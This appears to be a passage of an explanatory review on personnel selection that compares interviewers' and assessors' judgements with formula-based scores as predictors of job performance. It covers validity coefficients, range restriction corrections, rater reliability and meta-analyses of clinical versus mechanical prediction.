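# Human screeners' judgements and algorithmic scores as predictors of job performance

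## How candidates are scored and how a prediction is checked

Personnel selection is how an employer chooses whom to hire from a job's applicants. Most employers leave at least part of the choice to screeners, who judge candidates on the employer's behalf. Screeners include recruiters who read résumés, managers who interview, and psychologists who rate applicants for senior posts. Many employers also use scores computed by a fixed rule, such as a count of right answers on a test or the output of a statistical model. A screener's rating and a computed score are both predictions of how well a candidate will do in the job. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, check both kinds of prediction by recording them and later comparing them with how the person performed.

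### From application to first review

In an invented example, a distribution company needs a warehouse shift manager, and 100 people apply. Either a recruiter spends an afternoon reading the résumés and keeps 30, or software ranks all 100 by a machine-learned score. That score comes from a model fitted to past data, such as the résumés of people the company hired before. The 30 then take an online reasoning test, and a computer counts the right answers.

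The ten best candidates come to the warehouse. Each does a work sample, which is a task from the job (here, replanning a shift after two drivers call in sick), and an assessor marks the plan against a checklist. Each also has a structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer rates the answers on a fixed scale. Both scores are human ratings, because a person chooses each number. Finally, someone combines the results of the test, the work sample and the interview to pick one candidate.

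A year later, the new manager's supervisor gives her a 4 out of 5 in a performance review. This is the company's first real evidence about its choice, and it is another human rating. Only one of the 100 applicants has such a rating, which leads to range restriction, the distortion of a correlation that occurs when researchers know the outcomes only of the people an employer selected.

### In the head or by a rule

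Suppose the choice has come down to three finalists, with all their results on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Candidate | Reasoning test | Interview | Work sample | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The hiring manager looks over the rows, remembers how well Ben described handling a flooded loading bay, decides that a reasoning test matters little for someone so composed, and picks Ben. This is holistic judgement, in which a person mentally combines what they know about a candidate into an overall rating or decision. Older literature calls it clinical judgement. Mechanical combination, also called statistical or actuarial prediction, applies one fixed rule to the same information for every candidate. If the rule is to add the three numbers, Amira gets the job.

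Holistic and mechanical judgement differ only in how the information is combined, as Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*. The manager's choice of Ben is holistic even if the manager has excellent reasons and writes them down. The sum is mechanical even though it includes an interviewer's personal opinion of each candidate. Global impressions can also enter earlier, when candidates are rated. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* distinguishes a single overall rating of a person from separate ratings of several aspects, which must then be combined either holistically or mechanically. The rule always gives the same total for the same numbers, whereas two managers reading the table may disagree, and one manager may reach different judgements on different days.

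The simplest rule is to put all the predictors on the same scale and add them up, counting each equally. Psychologists call this unit weights. If the test had stayed on its original scale of 0 to 100, it would have counted for far more than an interview rating that runs from 1 to 5. With enough candidates, analysts usually restate each score as its distance from the average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. Regression weights take more work, because an analyst has to estimate them from past data so that the combined score best fits the outcome. That requires a few hundred past hires with known results, which few employers have.

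An employer may also choose the weights by hand. Meijer and colleagues score five hypothetical candidates for a middle-management job on an ability test, a conscientiousness scale, a biographical questionnaire and an interview. They first weight the four equally, then count the test and the interview double. The same candidate ranks first both times, but the third- and fourth-placed candidates swap. Equal (unit) weights work when every predictor is positively related to the outcome and to the other predictors. But if one predictor is strong and the rest are weak and overlap with it, adding the weak ones at full weight can give a worse forecast than using the strong one alone.

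### Validity

A single hire isn't enough to check a prediction. A company that has filled several hundred similar jobs can compute the correlation between the score or rating each person got at hiring and a later result, such as a performance review. This correlation, written r, is the validity of the score or rating. The later result is called the outcome measure or, by psychologists, the criterion. The company computes r by expressing each hiring score and each later result as a number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, multiplying each person's two numbers together, and averaging the products. The value of r ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

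The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) uses 400 made-up people to illustrate a correlation of .40 between test scores and job performance. Of the 100 with low scores, 47 are unacceptable at the job, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. About 45 percent of the high scorers perform above average or better, compared with 13 percent of the low scorers. Selecting people by test score would still cause errors in both directions, because it would let in the 2 unacceptable high scorers and keep out 2 low scorers who are superior performers.

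In a predictive study, researchers score applicants and wait to see how those hired perform. In a concurrent study, they avoid the wait by giving the test or interview to current employees and comparing the results with how those employees are doing now. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the concurrent share at about 80 percent of the studies in the field's meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Current employees may try less hard than applicants, and have less reason to fake their answers.

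### What a given r buys

Correlations are hard to feel, and two formulas help. The first gives the chance that a candidate in the top half on the predictor also lands in the top half on performance:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If predictor and performance have a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of candidates in the top half on the predictor who are also in the top half on performance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = .30 this is about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. In standard units, performance equals r·x + √(1 − r²)·e, where x is the predictor and e is the part of performance that the predictor does not account for. A plot of x against e is a round cloud, so the share of candidates in any wedge from the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. Candidates in the top half on the predictor fill an angle of π, and those who are also in the top half on performance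 fill an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the second angle by the first gives the formula.

The same number is also the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who scores higher on the first measure also scores higher on the second. Dunlap (1994) derived it this way in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. *CL*, a statistics handout from East Carolina University, gives both interpretations and applies them to the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate .40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63 percent chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's.

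The second formula is about averages. If an employer hires everyone above a cutoff, the average performance of those hired exceeds that of the whole applicant pool by

gain = r × (height of the bell curve at the cutoff ÷ share of applicants hired)

in standard deviations of performance. O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* defines the same ingredients. For the top fifth the height is .28, and .28 ÷ .20 = 1.40, so the gain is 1.40 × r. At r = .30 that comes to .42 standard deviations, which puts the average hire at about the 66th percentile of the applicants.

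| r | Chance that a top-half candidate is a top-half performer | Gain from hiring the top fifth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 53% | .14 |
| .20 | 56% | .28 |
| .30 | 60% | .42 |
| .40 | 63% | .56 |
| .50 | 67% | .70 |

The same correlations look weak in the middle column and much less so in the right-hand one. A validity of .30 helps little in choosing between two particular people, but it helps a firm that hires hundreds a good deal. The gain also depends on how selective the employer can be. At r = .30, an employer who has to take half of all applicants gains only .24 standard deviations in job performance, while one who takes the top twentieth gains .62. With a perfect predictor, an employer who takes the top fifth would gain 1.40, so r is also the fraction of the possible improvement that an employer gets.

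### What counts as having been right

All of this assumes the outcome measure is sound, but every outcome measure is flawed. The National Research Council divides the flaws into deficiency, where the measure leaves out important parts of the job, and contamination, where it picks up things that are not part of the job.

The most common measure of job performance is a supervisor's rating. It can cover the whole job, including parts that nobody counts. But it can be swayed by liking for the subordinate, prior expectations and a shared ethnic background, according to *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from SIOP, the industrial psychologists' professional society. In SIOP's example of contamination, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top test score and then rates that employee's decisions more highly, so the test looks valid partly because the supervisor believed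 it. An interviewer's judgement can look valid for the same reason when a manager who liked a candidate at interview later writes her review. It is also often unclear what a rating covers. Sackett and colleagues complain that studies report "overall performance" without recording whether the supervisor was thinking of the core tasks alone or also of helpfulness and misconduct. Asking employees to rate themselves does not resolve these problems. In *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis covering 37,752 people, employees' self-ratings correlated only .22 with their supervisors' ratings.

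Counts of output, such as sales or items scanned per minute, don't depend on a supervisor's opinion. But they usually leave out part of the job, as a cashier's speed doesn't reflect errors or rudeness. They can also depend on circumstances, as a salesperson's total depends partly on the territory. Training grades are plentiful and fairly reliable, and the American armed services long checked their entrance tests against them. But the grades came largely from written exams, so they depended on verbal ability more than the job might and left out the handling of equipment. Checking a written entrance test against a written exam also tends to make the test look more accurate.

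In the 1980s the military services built hands-on tests, in which an observer with a checklist watches a soldier do the task. These tests come closest to the work itself, but they show what people can do while being watched for a short time, when nearly everyone tries. Performance over an ordinary working month may be different. Scores on single tasks were also erratic. When Marine riflemen repeated the tasks, scores from the two occasions correlated .73 for land navigation but only .25 for hand grenades.

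Tenure, the time a person stays with an employer, is easy to record and matters to employers who pay for training. But it does not measure performance, because a mediocre employee may stay longer than an excellent one who leaves for a better offer. Promotion is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on vacancies and on a manager's judgement.

Much research on résumé screening has to check predictions against whether the candidate got an interview or an offer, the measure furthest from the job itself. These outcomes are other screeners' decisions, so a score that predicts them well agrees with those screeners. If they systematically overlooked good candidates, the score can overlook similar candidates and still look accurate.

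### Noise in the outcome

Even a measure free of bias contains noise, and noise lowers the correlation. If two supervisors rate the same employees, the correlation between their ratings is the interrater reliability. On the standard reading it is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects true performance, with the rest counting as error. Error of this kind has no connection with anything measured at hiring, so it adds to the spread of the ratings without adding to their overlap with the predictor. The result is

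observed r = true r × √reliability

For decades, the usual reliability figure for one supervisor's rating was .52. Shen, Cucina and colleagues defend it in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, noting that it comes from 40 samples and 14,650 employees and that other estimates fell between .45 and .60. The square root of .52 is .72, so even a perfect forecast of true performance would correlate only .72 with a supervisor's rating. If an interview rating has an observed validity of .25, dividing by .72 gives .35, its estimated correlation with true performance.

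Later estimates of the reliability of supervisors' ratings are higher, and Sackett and colleagues used .60. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) estimates .65 from 132 samples, using a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating. It advises against using any single figure because reliability is .57 for managers and .68 for everyone else. Correcting for a reliability of .65 raises the interview's correlation from .25 to .31.

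A deeper objection is that two supervisors may disagree because they have seen different parts of an employee's work, such as client meetings and the loading dock, and both may be right. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues found that differences tied to the rater made up more than 49 percent of the variation in supervisors' ratings, while a general impression of the employee, common to the raters, made up a little over 27 percent. They calculate that reliability rises considerably if even a moderate part of the rater differences is genuine information. Where two raters watch the same person at the same time, provisional estimates of reliability reach about .80, which would correct the interview's observed .25 to .28. Shen and colleagues answer that a company hires for its own benefit and not for one boss's,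 so it should want to predict the part of the ratings on which supervisors agree. That seems the right target, though it does not make the unshared part worthless. For this interview, the estimated gain from hiring the top fifth is between .39 and .49 standard deviations, depending on the reliability estimate.

Researchers who correct for noise in the outcome normally don't correct for noise in the predictor, because an employer has to decide with the actual interview rating, errors included. The correction also doesn't remove contamination. If supervisors knew candidates' test scores and this inflated the observed r, dividing by .72 inflates it further.

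When an interview rating and a test score are checked against the same outcome measure, correcting for that measure's unreliability divides both validities by the same number, so it cannot change which is higher. The choice of reliability figure affects the comparison only when the two validities come from different studies, for example, if interviews were checked on managers and tests on clerks.

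## What interview and assessor ratings predict on their own

Few employers hire anyone without an interview. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms a general impression. A structured interview, like the one for the warehouse job, fixes the questions and the rating scale in advance. For managers and other jobs where a poor hire is expensive, some employers run an assessment centre. Candidates spend a day or more on simulated work, such as a group discussion or a meeting with an actor playing an angry customer, while trained assessors watch and agree on an overall rating. Other employers use an individual assessment, in which a psychologist tests and interviews one candidate at a time and judges how well that person suits the job.

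For more than twenty years, psychologists took most of their validity figures from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reexamined the meta-analyses behind those figures, added newer ones, and estimated much lower validities for most predictors.

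| Predictor | Scored by | Average r before corrections | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Nine in ten settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | interviewer | .32 | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | answer key | .31 | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Biographical data | key fitted to past data | .30 | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work sample | mostly observers | .26 | .54 | .33 | .21 |
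| Cognitive ability test | answer key | .24 | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Assessment centre | assessors | .20 | .37 | .29 | .17 |
| Unstructured interview | interviewer | .13 | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

Human ratings rank both first and last among the predictors compared. A firm that hires the top fifth of its applicants on a structured interview would gain about .59 standard deviations of performance over hiring at random, compared with about .27 on an unstructured interview. Schmidt and Hunter's review gives one standard deviation of output as 48 percent of the average worker's output in managerial and professional jobs, and 19 percent in unskilled and semi-skilled ones. For managers, the structured interview would therefore add roughly 28 percent more output per hire than random hiring, and the unstructured interview 13 percent.

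The averages come from different sets of studies on different jobs, so a gap of a few hundredths, such as .42 against .40, is too small to rank two predictors. Each average also depends on which versions of a predictor it includes. Biographical data are answers to a questionnaire about a candidate's past, and the .38 applies when analysts estimated from past data which answers go with good performance. When experts decided which answers should count, the average was .22, and the gap held up in 18 data sets where researchers had scored the same questions both ways. Job-specific knowledge tests average .31 before corrections, but the average drops to .22 if one adds tests that have little to do with the job, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers.

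### How hiring distorts the evidence

The figures in the 1998 review were all corrected upward from much smaller correlations. For structured interviews, Schmidt and Hunter started with an average correlation of .28 from a 1994 meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues. Correcting for noise in supervisors' ratings raised this to .37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51. For unstructured interviews, the same corrections raised the average from .21, which came from only nine studies with 531 people, to .27 and then .38. The dispute is mostly about the correction for range restriction.

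A firm learns how people perform only if it hires them. If it hired them for their high interview ratings, those ratings vary little, which shrinks the correlation between rating and performance.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an interviewer and an algorithm each score all 1,000 of a firm's applicants. Among the 1,000, each set of scores correlates .35 with later performance, and the two sets correlate .40 with each other. The firm ignores the algorithm and hires the 200 people with the highest interview ratings. A year later, it has performance data only for those 200.

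The first step is to work out how much the spread of the ratings has shrunk. Let u be the standard deviation of the ratings among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the cutoff for the top fifth is .84 standard deviations above the average, and the people above it average 1.40, the same 1.40 as in the formula for gains. Then

u² = 1 − 1.40 × (1.40 − .84) = .22, so u = .47

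The spread has fallen by more than half. Write h for the interviewer's validity among all applicants. Among the 200, it becomes

h′ = u·h / √(1 − h² + u²·h²) = (.47 × .35) / √(1 − .1225 + .22 × .1225) = .17

The algorithm chose nobody, so its scores lose spread only to the extent that they overlap with the interviewer's ratings. Write a for the algorithm's validity among all applicants and s for the correlation between the two predictors. Among the 200, the algorithm's validity becomes

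a′ = (a − s·h·(1 − u²)) / √((1 − s²·(1 − u²)) × (1 − h²·(1 − u²)))

= (.35 − .40 × .35 × .78) / √(.875 × .904) = .24 / .89 = .27

The numerator is the covariance between score and performance that remains among the people hired. The two terms under the root are the variances of score and performance in that same group. The standard deviation of the algorithm's scores has fallen only to .94 of its value before selection.

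The algorithm and the interviewer predicted performance equally well among all applicants, each with a validity of .35. Among the 200 who were hired, the algorithm's validity was .27 and the interviewer's was .17, so an analyst who compared them only in that group would probably advise the firm to replace the interviewer. To match the algorithm in that group, the interviewer would need a validity of about .47 among all applicants. If the firm had hired on the algorithm's scores alone, the two figures would be reversed. A study of hired workers can therefore be biased against the rating used to hire them, which is often the human one because nearly every employer interviews. This bias is a particular concern when a study tests a new score on current employees and compares it with the interview ratings in their files.

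If the analyst knows the spread of ratings among the applicants, the distortion is easy to undo. Let U be 1 divided by u, here 2.14. The interviewer's validity among all applicants is

h = U·h′ / √(1 + h′²·(U² − 1))

which turns the .17 back into .35.

### Why the older corrections were too large

Most published studies do not report the spread among applicants, so meta-analysts averaged U over the few that did and applied the average to the rest. In the 1994 interview meta-analysis, 14 of 245 studies supplied a U. McDaniel and colleagues used the average of those 14, 1.47, to correct every correlation in the set.

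Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but argue that the few studies that supply U, which must be predictive because only predictive studies have applicants, do not represent the rest. Most of the studies are concurrent, and the employers in those had hired their staff on some basis other than the predictor under study. That predictor therefore lost little of its spread, like the algorithm in the example, and a correction that fits the interviewer's ratings is much too large for it.

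If an employer hires the top three in ten applicants on the predictor under study, the predictor's standard deviation among those hired falls to .52 of its original value. If the employer hires three in ten on something else that correlates .50 with the predictor, the standard deviation falls only to .90, or to .92 if the predictor is a test with a reliability of .80. Sackett and colleagues searched the literature and found no pair of common selection methods with a correlation much above .50, and most correlations were far lower. They conclude that the right correction in a concurrent study is usually below 10 percent, whereas the 1994 interview meta-analysis had added about 40 percent.

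Some older corrections rested on even less evidence. In a 2014 meta-analysis of interviews, Huffcutt and colleagues had no information about how employers in the concurrent studies had selected their staff. They assumed that the employers had screened out half the applicants with an ability test and then hired the best tenth of those they interviewed, or 5 percent overall. These assumptions raised the estimate for structured interviews to .70. In the predictive studies, the measured U implied that employers had hired about half of applicants. Sackett and colleagues applied the measured correction to the predictive studies, which were a quarter of the total, made no such correction to the rest, and got .45.

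Other meta-analysts inferred U from hiring rates, assuming that employers chose people only by the predictor under study. This can overstate U, as American college admissions show. Across 174 colleges that made offers to 62 percent of applicants on average, the hiring-rate method would give a U of 1.54 for SAT scores. The actual figure was 1.2, because colleges consider much more than the SAT.

Apart from work samples, cognitive ability tests had the largest revision in absolute terms. The old .51 came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service ran for decades. The employers had not seen the scores when they hired, yet Hunter's correction used a U of 1.5, which he calculated by pooling employees from many jobs as a substitute for applicants. For U to be that large, employers would have had to select very strictly on another test almost identical to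 this one. A later batch of 264 studies from the same programme had a U of 1.06.

Where they had no trustworthy U, Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction, because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate. This choice explains only part of the drop. Without the correction, the estimate for the unstructured interview falls from .38 to .27, and it falls further to .19 because the 2014 meta-analysis added 23 sets of results with weaker correlations. The estimate for work samples fell by .21 because a 2005 meta-analysis replaced a narrative review from 1974.

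### The dispute since 2022

In SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, Sackett called the 2022 article the most important of his career. Schmidt had died in 2021, shortly before Sackett's group finished the manuscript, so others have had to defend the older figures. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, set out conditions under which range restriction is substantial even in concurrent studies, for instance when the earlier hiring method correlated strongly with the predictor under study and the employer was very selective. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in the same journal with *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*. They say they favour correction wherever the information exists, but most concurrent studies don't report how the employer chose the staff. They also consider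 the conditions that Oh, Le and Roth describe too uncommon to make up most of a meta-analysis.

Other evidence supports the critics. Average u is around .90 for personality scales but around .70 for cognitive tests, so leaving both uncorrected ignores a real difference in range restriction. Correcting with a u of .70 would raise the cognitive test's validity from .31 to .42, equal to the structured interview's. Sackett's original objection applies to that average if it comes mainly from predictive studies. Two large reviews from the 1980s are harder to dismiss. They found much the same uncorrected validity in predictive and concurrent studies, but we would expect lower correlations in predictive studies if range restriction were far more severe there. Other differences between applicants and employees, such as how hard they try, could mask this effect, but nobody has shown that they do. Where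 applicant data are missing, some critics also propose taking the spread of scores among applicants nationwide and reducing it by about 10 percent, because an earlier study by Sackett himself found that applicant pools for single jobs were narrower by about that much.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that employers routinely select on ability without giving a test, by asking for degrees and holding interviews in which quick thinkers do well. People also drift towards jobs that suit their abilities, so the staff in any one job are already similar in ability. This drift is partly irrelevant, because an employer needs to know the validity among its own applicants, and much of the sorting happens before anyone applies. Selection by degree and interview is relevant to that validity. Interviews correlate only .30 to .38 with ability, which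 on Sackett's figures barely narrows the spread of test scores. But an employer's whole basis for hiring might correlate with ability more strongly than any single part of it, and hardly any studies record that basis.

The invented example also exposes a weakness in Sackett's argument. The algorithm's standard deviation dropped only to .94 among the people hired, which should call for a tiny correction. Yet its validity dropped from .35 to .27, and the formula with U raises it only to .29. The formula falls short because the interview also predicts performance. People with low algorithm scores were hired only if they had interviewed well, and people who interview well tend to perform better. Low scorers among the hired therefore perform better than low scorers in general, which makes the algorithm look less accurate than it is. Case IV, a common correction for such cases, leaves out this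 effect. *Revisiting Case IV* explains that the method assumes the unmeasured basis for hiring is unrelated to performance once the predictor is taken into account, which nobody can test. Sackett and colleagues used Case IV to check how much correcting for range restriction could raise their estimates, and found an increase of at most .04.

Working backwards from the equation for a′ gives an estimate of the missing part. Suppose employers had hired the top fifth of applicants on an unstructured interview that had a validity of .19 and correlated .38 with cognitive ability. A cognitive test with a validity of .31 among employees would then have a validity of about .34 among applicants. If the interview's validity was .38, as in the 1998 review, the test's would be about .39. If the basis for hiring had also correlated .70 with the test, the test's validity would be about .44. These rough figures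 suggest that the 2022 estimate for cognitive tests is somewhat low and that their validity would not reach the old .51 under ordinary hiring conditions.

The same applies to interviews, because firms that test a new structured interview on their staff have usually hired them through an older interview. If the two interviews correlate .44, the structured interview's validity of .42 rises to about .45 under the first assumption and .50 under the second. In both cases it remains higher than the cognitive test's.

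Newer studies have found even lower validity for cognitive tests. Griebie and colleagues pooled 113 studies from this century and found an average of .16 before corrections and .23 after. They suspect that the older studies, with their many manufacturing jobs, measured performance mainly as the quantity and quality of a person's own output, while employers now also rate teamwork. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, reanalysed 467 reports on the General Aptitude Test Battery and found that its validity also depended on how complex the job was. Kulikowski emphasises this because the old .51 applied to jobs of medium complexity and the new .31 to jobs of every kind. The all-jobs figure is fairer to compare with the interview averages, which also mix simple and complex jobs.

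### Assessment centres and psychologists' assessments

Assessment centres cost far more than an interview and predict job performance less well than a structured interview. With the outcome limited to job performance, three meta-analyses together give a correlation of .29 after corrections. Before corrections, the average was .25 in the oldest, published in 1987, and .17 and .20 in the others. Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of .37 came from the 1987 meta-analysis and combined job performance with success in training and promotion. The correlations in that meta-analysis were highest when the outcome was a rating of the person's potential, which is another opinion about the future and a poor measure of work already done.

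Because employers use assessment centres mostly for managers, the correction for noise should reflect how well supervisors agree about managers. Sackett's group later put that agreement at .46, which raises the estimate to .33. Using the .57 from the 2024 meta-analysis of supervisors' ratings would give about .30. Either way, an assessment centre predicts performance about as well as a cognitive test, which takes a fraction of the time.

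The 1998 and 2022 reviews leave out psychologists' individual assessments. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies in which an assessor evaluated one candidate at a time with several methods and combined the results by judgement. These assessors had more information than any interviewer has. Their recommendations helped to predict job performance, though how much varied considerably between studies. They were more accurate for managers than for other staff, and more accurate when the assessment included a cognitive ability test. Such a test predicts performance by itself, so it may account for some of the assessors' accuracy.

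Standardizing the content of the assessment made no difference to accuracy, and neither did having several assessors see each candidate. Ratings were more accurate when the same assessor saw all the candidates. The most likely reason is that assessors differ in how generous they are. One may rate a candidate "suitable" whom another would rate "suitable with reservations", so when candidates see different assessors, their ratings reflect the assessors' generosity as well as their own suitability. Some of the comparisons rest on very few studies. There is also considerable evidence of publication bias, the tendency of weak results to go unpublished, so the real accuracy is probably lower than the published accuracy. Among candidates for police and firefighting jobs, assessors' judgements had little relation to the candidates' results on standardized tests, and both predicted performance ratings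 only weakly.

### How far interviewers agree

Two interviewers often rate the same candidate differently. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a meta-analysis of 125 estimates of agreement (total sample 32,428), reports an average correlation between interviewers' ratings of .74 when they sit on one panel and .44 when they interview the candidate separately.

Panel members hear the same answers at the same time, so they can disagree only about how good the answers are. Separate interviewers can also differ because they meet the candidate on different days, when he may be rested or tired, and hear different answers, since people don't describe their last job the same way twice. A rating from a single interview contains all of this noise, so .44 is the relevant figure for most hiring. A good part of what an interviewer concludes would have been different with another interviewer on another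 day.

Averaging several interviewers' independent ratings cancels some of the noise. If separate ratings correlate .44 and are equally valid, the average of k ratings has a validity of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × .44))

Averaging two interviewers' ratings raises the validity of an unstructured interview from .19 to .22, and averaging four raises it to .25. The interviewers have to give their ratings before they talk to each other, since otherwise the second opinion is partly a copy of the first. Highhouse and Brooks (2023), in *Improving Workplace Judgments by Reducing Noise*, recommend independent averaging along with structure, by which they mean splitting a judgement into parts, agreeing on standards and applying them consistently.

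Some of a firm's interviewers will always have better records than others, but an interviewer who has rated 20 eventual hires can look very good or very bad by luck. A firm that gives all its interviews to the one with the best record may therefore not be choosing the best judge of talent. Van Iddekinge, Sager and Burnfield (2006), in *The Variability of Criterion-Related Validity Estimates Among Interviewers and Interview Panels*, found that for some combinations of interview rating and outcome measure, most or all of the difference in validity between interviewers was a statistical artefact.

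### What structure adds

Researchers have long agreed that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) cite three major meta-analyses that reached this conclusion between 1988 and 1994. Researchers agree less about what structure consists of. Campion and colleagues listed 15 elements, but in a large survey of interviewers and applicants, Chapman and Zweig could distinguish only four: consistent questions, standardized evaluation, more sophisticated questions, and rapport building. The two most common forms are the behavioural interview, which asks what the candidate did in a past situation, and the situational interview, which asks what the candidate would do in an imagined one.

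Consistent questions help because they make the ratings comparable. If one applicant for the warehouse job explains how she would replan a shift and another chats about football, their ratings will differ partly because the questions did. Standard questions improve agreement most when interviewers see candidates separately, because that is when they have the most to disagree about. A fixed scale that describes a good and a poor answer makes the evaluations more comparable too, and it stops the interviewer from deciding afterwards that composure was what mattered. Rating several qualities separately helps if a fixed rule combines the ratings, but there is no evidence that it helps if interviewers combine them in their heads.

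Less noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap between .19 and .42. If unstructured interviewers agreed at .44, removing all the noise from their ratings would raise the validity only to .19 ÷ √.44, or .29. Agreement is presumably lower for unstructured interviews, since .44 is an average over all kinds, but it would have to be about .20 for noise alone to explain the gap. The rest must come from what interviewers ask about. A candidate asked how to replan a shift after two drivers call in sick has to work through a small piece of the job, and the four best predictors in the 2022 ranking (structured interviews, job knowledge tests, biographical data with fitted weights and work samples) are all specific to the job. In an unstructured conversation, interviewers can easily spend the time on vivid but irrelevant things, and in some experiments people predicted worse with an interview than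 without one.

Human judgement therefore has no single validity to compare with an algorithm's. The same interviewer rating the same candidates may have a validity of .19 or .42, depending on the procedure, and procedures with the same name also vary a lot. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80 percent of structured interviews have validities between .18 and .66, and the middle 80 percent of unstructured interviews between −.01 and .39. About one structured interview in ten therefore predicts performance less well than the average unstructured one. Kulikowski illustrates the practical difficulty with Maria, a manager at a small local firm. She can buy a cognitive test but not a ready-made structured interview, and putting random questions in a fixed order will not produce one. She would have to work out what the job requires, write the questions and the scale, and train the interviewers.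 A firm with thousands of applicants for each opening can't interview them all, which is one reason for the interest in having software score recorded interviews.

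## Experts against formulas given the same information

An employer that uses tests, interviews and work samples has to combine several scores for each candidate into one decision. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared combining such information by judgement with combining it by formula, at first for parolees, students and psychiatric patients. In a 1943 paper, Theodore Sarbin compared two forecasts of first-term grades for 162 students who had entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. For one forecast, a clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into a regression equation whose weights came from an earlier group. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, made the other. They had the same two numbers, along with further test scores, an eight-page personal form, notes from a preliminary interview and an interview of their own. Among the 89 women, the equation's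 forecasts correlated .70 with grades and the counsellors' .69. Among the 73 men, the correlations were .45 and .35, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a group.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the same university, gathered 16 to 20 such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of a study that separates collecting information from combining it. Skilled case readers read a first interview with each client and rated several specific things about them. A crude formula that combined these ratings correlated .52 with clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. The same readers' direct predictions of progress from the interviews had no validity.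 Meehl's conclusion was cautious. Nearly all his studies predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he often knew little about how skilled the experts were.

A much larger count comes from a meta-analysis of 136 studies that Grove and colleagues published in full in 2000. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarizes it. The studies covered predictions about health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to success in a job. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly" meant a difference at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct predictions, or between correlations of .50 and .57. The 8 studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious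 in common, and the experts' training and experience made little or no difference. The best formulas used regression weights, while sums of raw scores that had not been put on a common scale did less well. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, cites a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions in which 52 percent favoured the formula, 10 percent the experts and 38 percent neither.

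### The 2013 meta-analysis

Jobs were only one of many things these studies predicted. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled the studies on work and education in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). They started from the conclusion that people collect information well but combine it less well, so the method of combining it matters more than the method of collecting it. This conclusion goes back to a 1966 review by Jack Sawyer.

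Kuncel and colleagues included a study only if it applied both methods to the same kinds of information and checked them against the same outcome measure. The experts could have information that the formula did not use, but not the reverse. Where a study offered several comparisons, Kuncel and colleagues chose the one with the most closely matched predictors. They left out formulas whose makers had tried many predictors and kept those that correlated best with the outcome, because this makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Seventeen studies with 25 samples qualified. Two of the studies had thousands of people, so the meta-analysis counted each as if it had the median size of the others, to keep it from dominating the results.

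| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, uncorrected | Formula, best weights for the population | Formula, same weights on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .47 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement | 5 | .36 | .50 | .42 | .36 |
| Training performance | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .48 | .59 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .48 | .47 | .46 |

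The formula had a higher uncorrected correlation than the experts' judgements in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 graduate students, for whom faculty ratings correlated .74 with later success, compared with .54 for the formula's scores.

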